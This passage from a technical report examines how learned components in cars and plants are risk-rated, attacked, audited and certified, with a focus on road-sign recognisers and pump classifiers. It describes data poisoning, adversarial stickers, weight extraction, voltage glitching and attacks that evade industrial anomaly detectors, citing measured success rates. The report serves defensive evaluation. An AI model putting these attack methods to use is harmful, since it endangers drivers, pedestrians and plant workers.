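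4. **Attack paths.** The analyst works out the actions an attacker needs to take, such as buying a spare camera unit, reading out its weights, calculating a sticker pattern and attaching the sticker to a sign.
5. **Feasibility.** Each path receives a rating from very low to high.
6. **Risk value.** Impact and feasibility together give a number from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the most feasible one.
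7. **Treatment.** The maker avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. It could avoid this one by not letting road signs control the speed, or reduce it by retraining the model and checking its output against a map.

The standard gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

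The next table applies this scale to the sign recogniser. The points for each level come from the standard, but the levels chosen here are illustrative, and another analyst could choose differently. For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 2 when feasibility is very low and 3 when it is low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) confirms that high feasibility gives the maximum of 5.

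| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False model sent through the maker's update server | 17 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 33 | Very low | 2 |
| Poisoned images in a public dataset | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | High | 5 |
| Poisoned images in the maker's own protected dataset | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 23 | Low | 3 |
| Sticker that the attacker has to develop | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | Low | 3 |
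| Sticker copied from a published method | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | High | 5 |

### Where the method works unchanged

The method works well for the weights because the maker can protect them with signatures and access controls, as with the pump controller's model file. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied TARA to a vehicle's perception system, including sign recognition, and identified six assets. They judged that the limitations of neural networks do not directly affect three of them: the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the pipeline for training and updating models.

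A thorough analyst would also consider physical attacks on the chip that stores the weights. In voltage glitching, an attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that it skips a security check. Breier and Hou cite one such attack that extracted a complete firmware image in about three days, and basic equipment costs tens of dollars. An attack that needs expert skill and specialised equipment scores 11 points, or high feasibility, for someone with a spare unit in a laboratory. It scores 21, or low feasibility, for a stranger who would have to remove the unit from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed.

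For the sign recogniser, the spare unit is the more relevant case. All cars with the same software version normally have the same weights, so someone who extracts them from one scrapyard unit has the model used in all those cars. Stealing the weights injures nobody by itself, but it can make it much easier to design a sticker that fools the recogniser. An assessor who treats the confidentiality of the weights only as a trade-secret issue would miss this safety risk.

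### Where feasibility ratings fit poorly

Attacks on the training data are harder to rate. The window of opportunity normally describes an attacker's access to the vehicle or component, but someone who poisons a public image collection may act before the car exists. The table therefore treats the window as access to the dataset, so the rating depends mainly on where the images come from. Pavlitska and colleagues rate poisoning as highly feasible because they consider it easy to inject images. That is plausible for public data but less so for images that a maker records and stores itself.

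To measure an attacker's effort, Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, poisoned half of the training images for a classifier of German road signs and recorded the number of steps, the time and the computing resources used. They could not combine these into one value for effort because seconds, steps and memory have no common scale. The recorded time, about 17 minutes, covered only the computation. A real attacker would first have to get the images into the maker's dataset.

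In the table, publishing a working method for the sticker attack lowers its score from 23 points to 4 and raises the risk from 3 to 5, although nothing in the car has changed. Breier and Hou found the same effect for attacks on chips, where a later attacker needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. The scale amplifies the effect because it gives 4 points for time to an attack that takes up to a month and 17 to one that takes up to six months. A maker therefore has to follow research on attacks and revise its ratings, which the monitoring duty in R155 supports.

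The two simpler methods in the standard fit even less well. One uses only the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network is highly feasible, one from an adjacent network is medium, one that needs local access is low, and one that needs physical access is very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software flaws:

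$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

Here $V$ is the attack vector, $C$ the complexity of the attack, $P$ the privileges the attacker needs and $U$ whether a user has to act. For a physical attack, $V$ is 0.20 and the product of the other three factors is at most 0.556, so $E$ cannot exceed 0.91. The standard rates everything up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods rate every physical attack as very low, regardless of how well the maker has protected the component.

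These categories describe how an attacker gets into a device, but someone can alter a road sign without getting into the car or even touching it. The attacker may not have to touch a sign either, since BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* notes that cameras also recognise signs projected onto a building or shown on an electronic billboard. If the impact is severe, an analyst who classes the attack as physical gets very low feasibility and a risk value of 2, while one who classes the attacker as "adjacent" to the car gets medium feasibility and a risk value of 4.

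The choice matters because the authority focuses its tests on high risks, so a value of 2 makes a test of the sticker less likely. The standard also has four assurance levels for how rigorous the maker's security work should be. Its example assigns a physical attack with a severe impact to level 2, the lowest level for that impact. Pavlitska and colleagues reached a more sensible result for a sticker that makes a network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rated its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to be nearby, and the risk as high. But they justified each rating with a short phrase instead of points, so another analyst could not easily reproduce it.

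Breier and Hou propose that a chip maker receive no credit for resistance to an attack until it has evidence of that resistance. The same rule would suit learned components. The analyst would then assume that a published sticker attack works on the sign recogniser until tests show otherwise, though the rule would not determine which tests are good enough.

### The trial audit by BSI, ZF and TÜViT

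In the AIMobilityAuditPrep project, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) worked with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT to explore what such evidence could look like. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues argue in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* that R155 and the functional safety standard ISO 26262 do not consider AI and that auditors apply them only to traditional systems.

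R155 has no requirement specific to trained models, so the first part of this claim is correct for that regulation. The second part is too strong as a description of the law. R155 applies to every vehicle in its scope that has an electronic control unit, and its risk assessment must include all relevant risks. A maker that leaves its sign recogniser out of the assessment does not comply. However, the rules lack tests and thresholds by which an auditor could judge the maker's answer.

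The project team wrote 50 requirements to fill this gap. They cover performance, robustness, explanation of the model's decisions, monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. The team graded how strongly it recommends each requirement for each of the four risk classes in ISO 26262. An auditor checks some requirements by measurement and others by examining evidence such as code and records.

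The team compared ten driving functions for a trial and chose sign recognition because it is simple, cheap to build and easy to attack. They trained a common type of image network on a public collection of German signs in 43 classes. Given images already cropped to the sign, the network classified more than 99% correctly under normal conditions. The team then audited it against three requirements. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) gives the exact counts.

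| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | More than 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 images correct (78.7%) | Fail |
| The same, with an attack as the worst case | More than 90% accuracy on manipulated images | 552 of 2,580 images correct (21.4%) | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of code and documentation | Three datasets with no images in common | Pass |
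| Explanations show what the model's decisions depend on | Heat maps for 60 images of each class | The centre of the image had most influence | Pass |

The two failures show that a model with almost perfect accuracy on ordinary images can do very badly under conditions an auditor might reasonably choose. They provide little evidence about commercial products, because the team trained the network without the altered images that developers often add to make a model more robust. The attack also changed the image files directly, whereas Alagarswamy and colleagues consider attacks on real signs a greater threat.

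The verdicts depend heavily on choices that the requirements leave open. The team set the 90% threshold as an example and wrote that experts would have to justify it for a real product. With a threshold of 75%, the network would have passed the rain test. Accuracy also counts every error equally, although reading 30 as 80 is far more dangerous than reading 80 as 30.

The two passes are less convincing than they look. Datasets with no images in common can still contain pictures of the same sign from the same drive, the flaw Vieira and colleagues found in research on bearings. The team knew of this problem and warned against splitting a single recording across datasets. The heat maps are also weak evidence because the images were cropped to centre the sign. A bright centre shows that the network responded to the sign, but not that it relied on the digits.

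### From the trial to the United Nations

BSI continued the work in a second project, AIMobilityAudit. According to von Twickel, its plans included more complex systems, industrial-quality products, tests of existing defences and a technical guideline for vehicle approval.

In January 2025, BSI presented the results to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, which prepares changes to R155. One of its two documents was BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). The meeting's agenda, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, lists the guidelines under an item for exchanging views on AI, not as a proposal to amend a regulation.

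The guidelines have had no visible effect on R155 so far. Two proposals on R155 from May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also records, deal with equipment connected to vehicles and with converted vehicles. The UN's vehicle regulators had already adopted a general document on AI in June 2024, which recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment but does not set a test. BSI has since drafted audit criteria for AI called A5. According to usd's *A5*, an article by a security consultancy, the first criteria are a baseline for any technology and application, so they are not specific to vehicles.

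## Can a model's resistance to manipulated inputs be certified?

A laboratory can certify that a model withstands particular manipulations within stated limits, but no method can do so for all manipulations. Mathematical proofs usually cover only changes far smaller than a sticker on a road sign. Experiments show that a model's own error rate poorly predicts how often an attack on the complete product will succeed.

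### Attacks on sign recognition in cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recogniser. Most other researchers attacked academic models, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks also work on ordinary cars. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

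The tests used attacks that hide a sign from the car. Wang and colleagues reproduced three published methods and applied each to two publicly available types of model, without access to the cars' own software. Testing these on five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times, in afternoon sun and at 5 mph.

The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the rest. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car. One of them used a method with a reported success rate below 20%, so this car was easier to fool with that method than the academic models were.

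The cars' memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four remembered a sign after seeing it for one second. They still reacted to it when they drove past the spot a minute after the researchers had hidden it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If there are $n$ such moments and an attack works with probability $q$ at each, independently of the others, then

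$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $n = 5$, the attacker hides the sign in 33% of cases but makes a fake sign register in more than 99.9%. Consecutive images from a real camera resemble one another, so the true difference may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues designed a measure that accounts for this memory and used it to recalculate the success rates of the three hiding methods against models the attacker knew fully. The rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. One of the methods can also create fake signs. Against models unfamiliar to the attacker, its recalculated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

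Memory cannot fully explain the results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The results are reassuring about copied attacks that hide signs, but they do not cover patterns tailored to one car. The road tests also included no attempts to make a car read one speed limit as another, the error that would matter most for a recogniser that controls speed.

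### Attacks on complete driving systems

Errors in a single image can have little effect on a driverless car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not change the vehicle's behaviour once tracking, planning and control were included. It therefore calls for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle responds to its sensor input.

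Such tests can reveal dangers that image tests miss. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked end-to-end driving models with changing images on the back of a vehicle in front. They tried to make the victim vehicle drive to a destination of the attacker's choice while still obeying traffic rules. They succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator and also diverted a small model car. They did not test a production vehicle, and some of their tests assumed that the attacker had the victim's driving model or a similar one.

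Each turn in such an attack can look like normal driving, so a test that counts misread images or collisions would record no failure. An evaluator would have to compare the whole journey with the planned route.

### Learned detectors in plants

Plants use anomaly detectors to notice attacks and faults in their measurements. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026, Argonne National Laboratory, US) compares 11 detectors on recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels and a simulated chemical plant with 53. Blakely altered normal recordings to represent typical attacks and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

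The table shows the share of altered moments that the best detector of each type flagged, for the seven disturbances Blakely could apply to both processes. The changes were moderate and stayed within each channel's permitted range, so they would not have triggered a simple limit alarm. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, such as checking readings against their usual correlations.

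| Disturbance | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant | Classical, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 79% | 0% | 100% |
| Related channels moved together | 41% | 2% | 100% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 34% | 1% | 6% |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1% | 12% | 100% |
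| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real plant, the neural detectors never flagged more than 12% of the altered moments, including in two further disturbances that the simulator could not represent. An operator might still notice an attack from a few flagged moments. But a supplier who had tested a neural detector only on the simulator would have greatly overstated its performance on this plant.

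The results do not prove that classical methods are better in general. Blakely compared four classical detectors with only two neural ones and did not tune any of them for a particular process. The plant also ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects learned detectors to do better where a process often starts, stops or changes. The two processes also differ in other ways, so simulation may not be the only reason for the drop.

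A detector's good average score can hide a type of disturbance that it fails to detect. One classical detector separated four of the disturbances perfectly from normal data but did no better than chance when a reading moved by a constant amount. It measures only how fast readings change, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

Blakely's disturbances did not adapt to the detectors. An attacker who learns to avoid detection is more dangerous. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Baiting AI*, using a liquid-mixing testbed with a Siemens controller and five neural detectors. Their attacks reduced the share of intrusions detected by 17–28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29–69% with partial knowledge and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. Testers therefore have to report what the attacker knew. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control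 Systems* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, also warns against treating good detection on clean data as evidence of resistance to attack.

### Testing with known attacks

The simplest evidence comes from attacking the model and counting its errors, as the BSI team did in its trial audit. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes many methods for this, including some that require no knowledge of the model's internals. It also discusses test coverage, for example how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate. High coverage does not limit how many errors remain, because an error can depend on a rare combination of neurons that the tests activated only separately.

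If a test attack succeeds, the model has a proven weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence. When an attack fails in all of $n$ independent runs, its true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The team estimated that 30 runs per test would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. Even 30 failures without a success would only lower the limit to 9.5%, and an evaluator would need 299 to get it below 1%. These limits apply only to one pattern on one sign in the tested conditions.

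A model can also pass a test because its internal calculations make attacks hard for the search program to find. Another search method may find an attack quickly, so evaluators should use several methods and include attacks designed against the model's particular defences.

### Formal verification of a network

Formal verification replaces a sample of attacks with a proof about every change within a boundary. The evaluator chooses an input $x$ and a largest permitted change $\varepsilon$ for each of its values. A program then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every $x'$ that satisfies

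$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i$$

A tiny version of the pump classifier shows how this works. It has two inputs and two neurons, and a positive score $s$ means "abnormal":

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

For $x = (1.0,\, 0.8)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.7 and 0.9. Therefore $h_1$ is at least 0.6 and $h_2$ at most 0.4, so $s$ is at least 0.2. The program has proved that no permitted change can turn "abnormal" into "normal".

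With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the same method gives $h_1 \ge 0.4$ and $h_2 \le 0.6$, which guarantees only that $s \ge -0.2$. The proof therefore fails, even though no permitted change makes the score negative. The bound is too loose because the lowest $h_1$ requires $x_1 = 0.8$ and the highest $h_2$ requires $x_1 = 1.2$, which cannot both be true. A more exact program treats the cases $h_2 = 0$ and $h_2 > 0$ separately and finds the true minimum, 0.2.

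This exactness can take a lot of computation because every neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. The small gas-pump classifier described at the start had 384 neurons in its inner layers, so a network of that size could require up to $2^{384}$ cases if it used neurons of this type. Verification programs can eliminate most cases early, but for large image networks they often have to use rougher bounds, which may fail to prove that a model is resistant even when it is.

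A completed proof covers one input, one boundary and one set of weights. An evaluator can repeat it for thousands of recordings, but cannot extend it to every picture of a 30 km/h sign, because they cannot write a formula that describes all such pictures. The proof does not show whether the original answer was correct, and the evaluator has to run the program again after the model is retrained.

Verification suits the pump classifier better than the sign recogniser because the pump classifier has fewer inputs and engineers can relate a boundary to a physical quantity, such as the sensor's error range. The soft pad under the sensor would need a different boundary, because it weakens the whole signal instead of changing each value slightly.

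### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large to verify exactly. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If $f$ is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

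where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the most frequent answer has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half. Then no change smaller than $R$ can alter the answer of $g$:

$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values.

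The formula follows from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that get the right answer from all others. With any other shape of boundary, an attacker would have to move the image at least as far. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the right side of a flat boundary, the image is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from it, and an attacker has to move the image that far before half of the copies cross.

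With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the guarantee is

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58$$

Now suppose someone puts a sticker on the sign that covers 20 by 20 pixels of the image and changes each colour value by 0.5. With three colours per pixel, the sticker alters 1,200 values, and its size is

$$\sqrt{20 \times 20 \times 3 \times 0.5^2} = \sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$$

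The sticker's change to the image is about 30 times the guaranteed radius, so the calculation cannot determine whether the sticker would fool the model. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.5 to one colour value of a single pixel, but not the same change to two colour values.

More noise increases the radius, but to cover this sticker at $p = 0.99$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 7.4, more than seven times the range from black to white, and no recogniser could read a sign through that much noise. Testing more noisy copies helps little. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, the evaluator could claim a $p$ of only about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, which would increase the radius to 0.95.

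An evaluator also has to check which classifier the maker installs. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, which is slower than the network $f$ because it has to process many copies of every camera image. If the maker tests $g$ but installs $f$, the guarantee doesn't cover the product.

Other methods address stickers directly by classifying many partial views of an image and taking a vote. If a sticker of limited size can affect at most $k$ views, and the winning answer leads by more than $2k$ votes, the sticker cannot change the result. However, no method that reads only the image can protect against every sticker large enough to cover the first digit of a speed limit. An attacker could print an 8 over the 3 on a 30 sign, and the image would show 80. Only other information, such as a map, could reveal the error.

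### The proposal to use SESIP

None of these methods is yet an established requirement for vehicle components. *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem* (Wallace Ruiz, June 2026) proposes certifying AI components under SESIP, a method for evaluating the security of connected products. The industry association GlobalPlatform developed SESIP, and Forestieri and Wallace (2026) report that it has become the European standard EN 17927 and that leading chip makers use it widely. Wallace Ruiz, who works for the testing company DEKRA and chairs SESIP's automotive working group, has an interest in the scheme's growth.

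The evaluation would cover the model and its weights, the code that runs before and after it, its interfaces, its software dependencies, and the mechanisms for updates and retraining. Covering nearly the whole learned component is an advantage over evaluating the model alone. A maker could also reuse existing certificates for parts such as secure boot. Wallace Ruiz thinks full certification under Common Criteria, an older and more demanding scheme, could be difficult for AI systems that change.

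Under the draft requirement, a named attack pattern kept within a stated perturbation boundary must not raise the prediction error above a stated error boundary. The maker fills in the attack pattern and both boundaries. For example, a maker might specify that stickers covering up to 5% of a sign must not cause the sign recogniser to misread more than 2% of signs. The evidence required depends on the SESIP level.

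| SESIP level | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Random changes or publicly available attack tools |
| 3 | State-of-the-art attacks, including attacks specific to the field of use |
| 4 and 5 | Formal or semi-formal arguments for robustness |

Random changes are a very weak test. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically has a size of about 28. A network that tolerates this noise in 99% of cases still has a guaranteed radius of only 0.58, because random noise rarely pushes an image in the direction an attacker would choose. Public attack tools search for that direction, so the evidence for two products at level 2 could be very different.

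At the higher levels, a formal argument may cover tiny changes to every pixel, whereas a level 3 test may use real stickers. Unless levels 4 and 5 also require the level 3 tests, a product certified at those levels could have less evidence that it resists stickers, the more likely attack, than a product certified at level 3.

Wallace Ruiz lists what SESIP still lacks for this purpose:

- functional requirements specific to the security of AI in operation;
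- assurance requirements for the life cycle, retraining, adversarial testing and dependencies;
- a catalogue of attack methods for AI.

He also suggests considering extensions to SESIP's patch management for model updates and retraining. The missing catalogue is the most serious gap, because without it each laboratory would choose its own attacks and buyers could not compare the results.

### The European standards

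ETSI published its baseline for AI security as the specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and replaced it in December with a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Its 13 principles cover a model's life from design to disposal. They apply to AI in general, so makers have to work out what they mean for a pump or a car.

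ETSI requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. Developers must test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and should use independent testers with relevant skills. However, ETSI sets no error rate, attack strength or number of tests, so a supplier whose recogniser misreads 2% of manipulated signs and one whose recogniser misreads 40% could both claim to meet the requirement.

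The rule on unresolved threats is more concrete, requiring a developer that cannot remove a threat to inform the operator, who must inform the users. A supplier that knows of a sticker attack it cannot stop would therefore have to disclose it, whether or not the law treats the weakness as a vulnerability. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

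A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess conformity. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. That month, ETSI (2026) released TS 104 008, a method for automatically and continuously assessing AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Such a method can repeat a test after every change, but someone still has to choose the test and the passing score.

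The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard, prEN 18282, to support the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, went out for comment in May 2026. According to DIN's German edition of the draft (2026), the public could comment until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the standard in January 2027. Makers who follow it can be presumed to meet the law only after the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

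The draft is more detailed than ETSI's baseline. It has separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks with manipulated inputs. Its clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of tests and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Other clauses cover acceptance criteria and the life-cycle events that trigger new tests.

CEN-CENELEC promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but it also lets makers use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify it in the technical documentation. Without a common passing score, an assessor could find it hard to reject a well-written justification. The draft expressly gives no guarantee against all possible attacks, which is realistic.

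### Should a certificate set a numerical threshold?

With a threshold, a model can fail the test, as BSI's network did with manipulated images. A buyer could also compare two products against the same threshold, and a laboratory could repeat the test after an update to see whether resistance had fallen.

The main objection is that attackers can use patterns that were not tested. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), for example, describes a new attack that uses invisible infrared light to make sign classifiers err. A certificate based on tests with printed stickers would give no protection against it. Publishing a test can also make its scores less reliable, because makers may train their models on exactly the tested patterns, which raises the score but may not improve resistance to others.

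This objection rules out a general claim such as "resistant to manipulated inputs", but not a threshold for named attacks. In the risk ratings for the sign recogniser, a sticker copied from a published method received the highest risk value. A test with published attacks measures that risk. It provides much less evidence about new patterns developed by an expert, so the maker has to address those through maps, other sensors, limits on what the model controls, and monitoring.

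Choosing what to measure matters at least as much as choosing the threshold. In cars that remember signs, a limit on misread images would have overstated the danger of hidden signs and understated the danger of fake ones. The threshold should therefore apply to what the complete product does, such as the speed the car selects or whether the pump stops. Makers can still test the model alone to find weaknesses at low cost before they test the product.

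A usable certificate would name the attacks, their permitted strength, the attacker's knowledge, the test conditions, the number of runs and the exact version of the model. It would also need an expiry date or a requirement to repeat the tests when the catalogue of attacks changes. SESIP's draft requirement has places for the attacks, their permitted strength and the permitted error, but nobody has yet agreed on the values.

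## When may a learned component carry a safety function?

A learned component may carry a safety function if its maker can show that it fails rarely enough for the danger involved. Safety standards include accepted methods for showing this for relays, processors and hand-written programs, but not yet for most neural networks. Engineers therefore usually assign the safety function to a conventional device and run the model alongside it. This arrangement works for many pumps, but only partly for a car that reads road signs.

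The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), uses the established definition of a safety function as one intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. Stopping a pump counts as a safety function if the purpose is to keep a broken bearing from throwing metal at a worker, but not if it is only to save the cost of a new bearing.

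### Why a security certificate does not settle safety

A pump controller can pass a security evaluation even if its classifier misses faults, so a safety assessor also needs to know how often the classifier fails when nobody is attacking it.

Good safety figures do not show that a component is secure either. A pattern that makes a sign recogniser misread a sign may appear on only one sign in a million, but an attacker can print that pattern and stick it on a sign outside a school.

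Security and safety can also conflict. A controller that will not start with an altered model file keeps out an intruder's model, but it also leaves the pump stopped, which can be the greater danger. The security and safety engineers therefore have to agree in advance what the controller does when a check fails.

### How safety standards grade reliability

IEC 61508 is the basic functional safety standard for electronic systems. *AI at work* (2021) lists standards derived from it, including IEC 62061 for machines and IEC 61511 for the process industry. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and engineers choose one based on the severity and likelihood of harm. These levels are unrelated to the four security levels of IEC 62443.

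The level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for a function that acts continuously or more than once a year. For a function that acts less often, such as an emergency stop, it limits the probability that the function fails when it has to act. The last two columns show how much failure-free testing would support the upper limit of each range with 95% confidence.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free hours | Failure-free demands |
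|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1% to 10% | 300,000 | 29 |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% to 1% | 3 million | 299 |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30 million | 2,995 |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300 million | 29,956 |

The hours follow from the assumption that failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5% when

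$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

A single pump would need 34 years to collect the operating hours required for SIL 1. A manufacturer with 1,000 identical devices in use collects 8.8 million hours in a year, which is enough for SIL 2 if all the devices run the same model in similar conditions and somebody would notice a failure.

Bearing faults are rare, so the pump's shutdown falls under the limits for failure on demand. KSB's recordings came from 108 pumps. Even if each had supplied one independent fault and the classifier had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.7%. That rate would meet the limit for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2.

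However, a component cannot achieve a safety integrity level through test counts alone. The numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a broken relay. IEC 61508 handles design errors, which it calls systematic failures, mainly by prescribing careful development methods. A frozen classifier that always mislabels a certain recording has a systematic failure, but most of the prescribed methods assume that an engineer wrote the behaviour down. According to ISO/IEC, mature safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

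ISO 26262, the standard for vehicles, works in a similar way. The maker rates each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the situation occurs and by how easily the driver can control it. These ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or the grade QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the requirements derived from a safety goal inherit its ASIL, and that the ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method.

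A sign recogniser that only displays the speed limit might be rated QM. The same model would probably be rated ASIL D in a driverless car that uses its output to set the speed, because the harm can be fatal, the situation is common and nobody can intervene.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 helps developers decide whether existing standards are enough for a given use of AI. Its identical Indian edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), sets out six usage levels. The pump examples in the table are illustrative.

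| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | The classifier alone decides when to stop a dangerous pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model checks the shutdown's sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates part of the shutdown's program |
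| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it | The classifier stops the pump early, so the shutdown has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer forecasts electricity costs |

The developer then assigns the technology to a class. Class I technology, such as a linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand, fits existing safety standards completely. Class II technology fits them only partly, but additional methods can close the gap. No known methods can close the gap for class III technology. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the program library that multiplies a network's weights may be class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be class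 II or III.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards suffice | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate set of methods known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards suffice | Existing standards suffice | Existing standards suffice |

The scheme also requires all training at levels A1 to C to take place during development, so only a model at level D may continue to learn in the plant.

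The boundary between classes II and III determines whether a network may be used for safety at all, yet which side a network falls on depends on whether an assessor finds the additional methods convincing. A small pump classifier has a good case for class II because engineers can verify how it responds to small changes, while an end-to-end driving model has a much weaker case.

Even the usage level can be disputed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a warning system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can burn at concentrations from 4% in air. One model estimates the size of a leak and another forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the gas reaches the flammable limit. If it does reach the limit, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the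 valves, whatever the models forecast.

Level C fits the models better than level D, which Flehmig and colleagues assign because the models cannot interfere with the shutdown. The forecasts are meant to avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. Under level C, the developers would have to meet additional requirements for the models, and the models could not learn in use.

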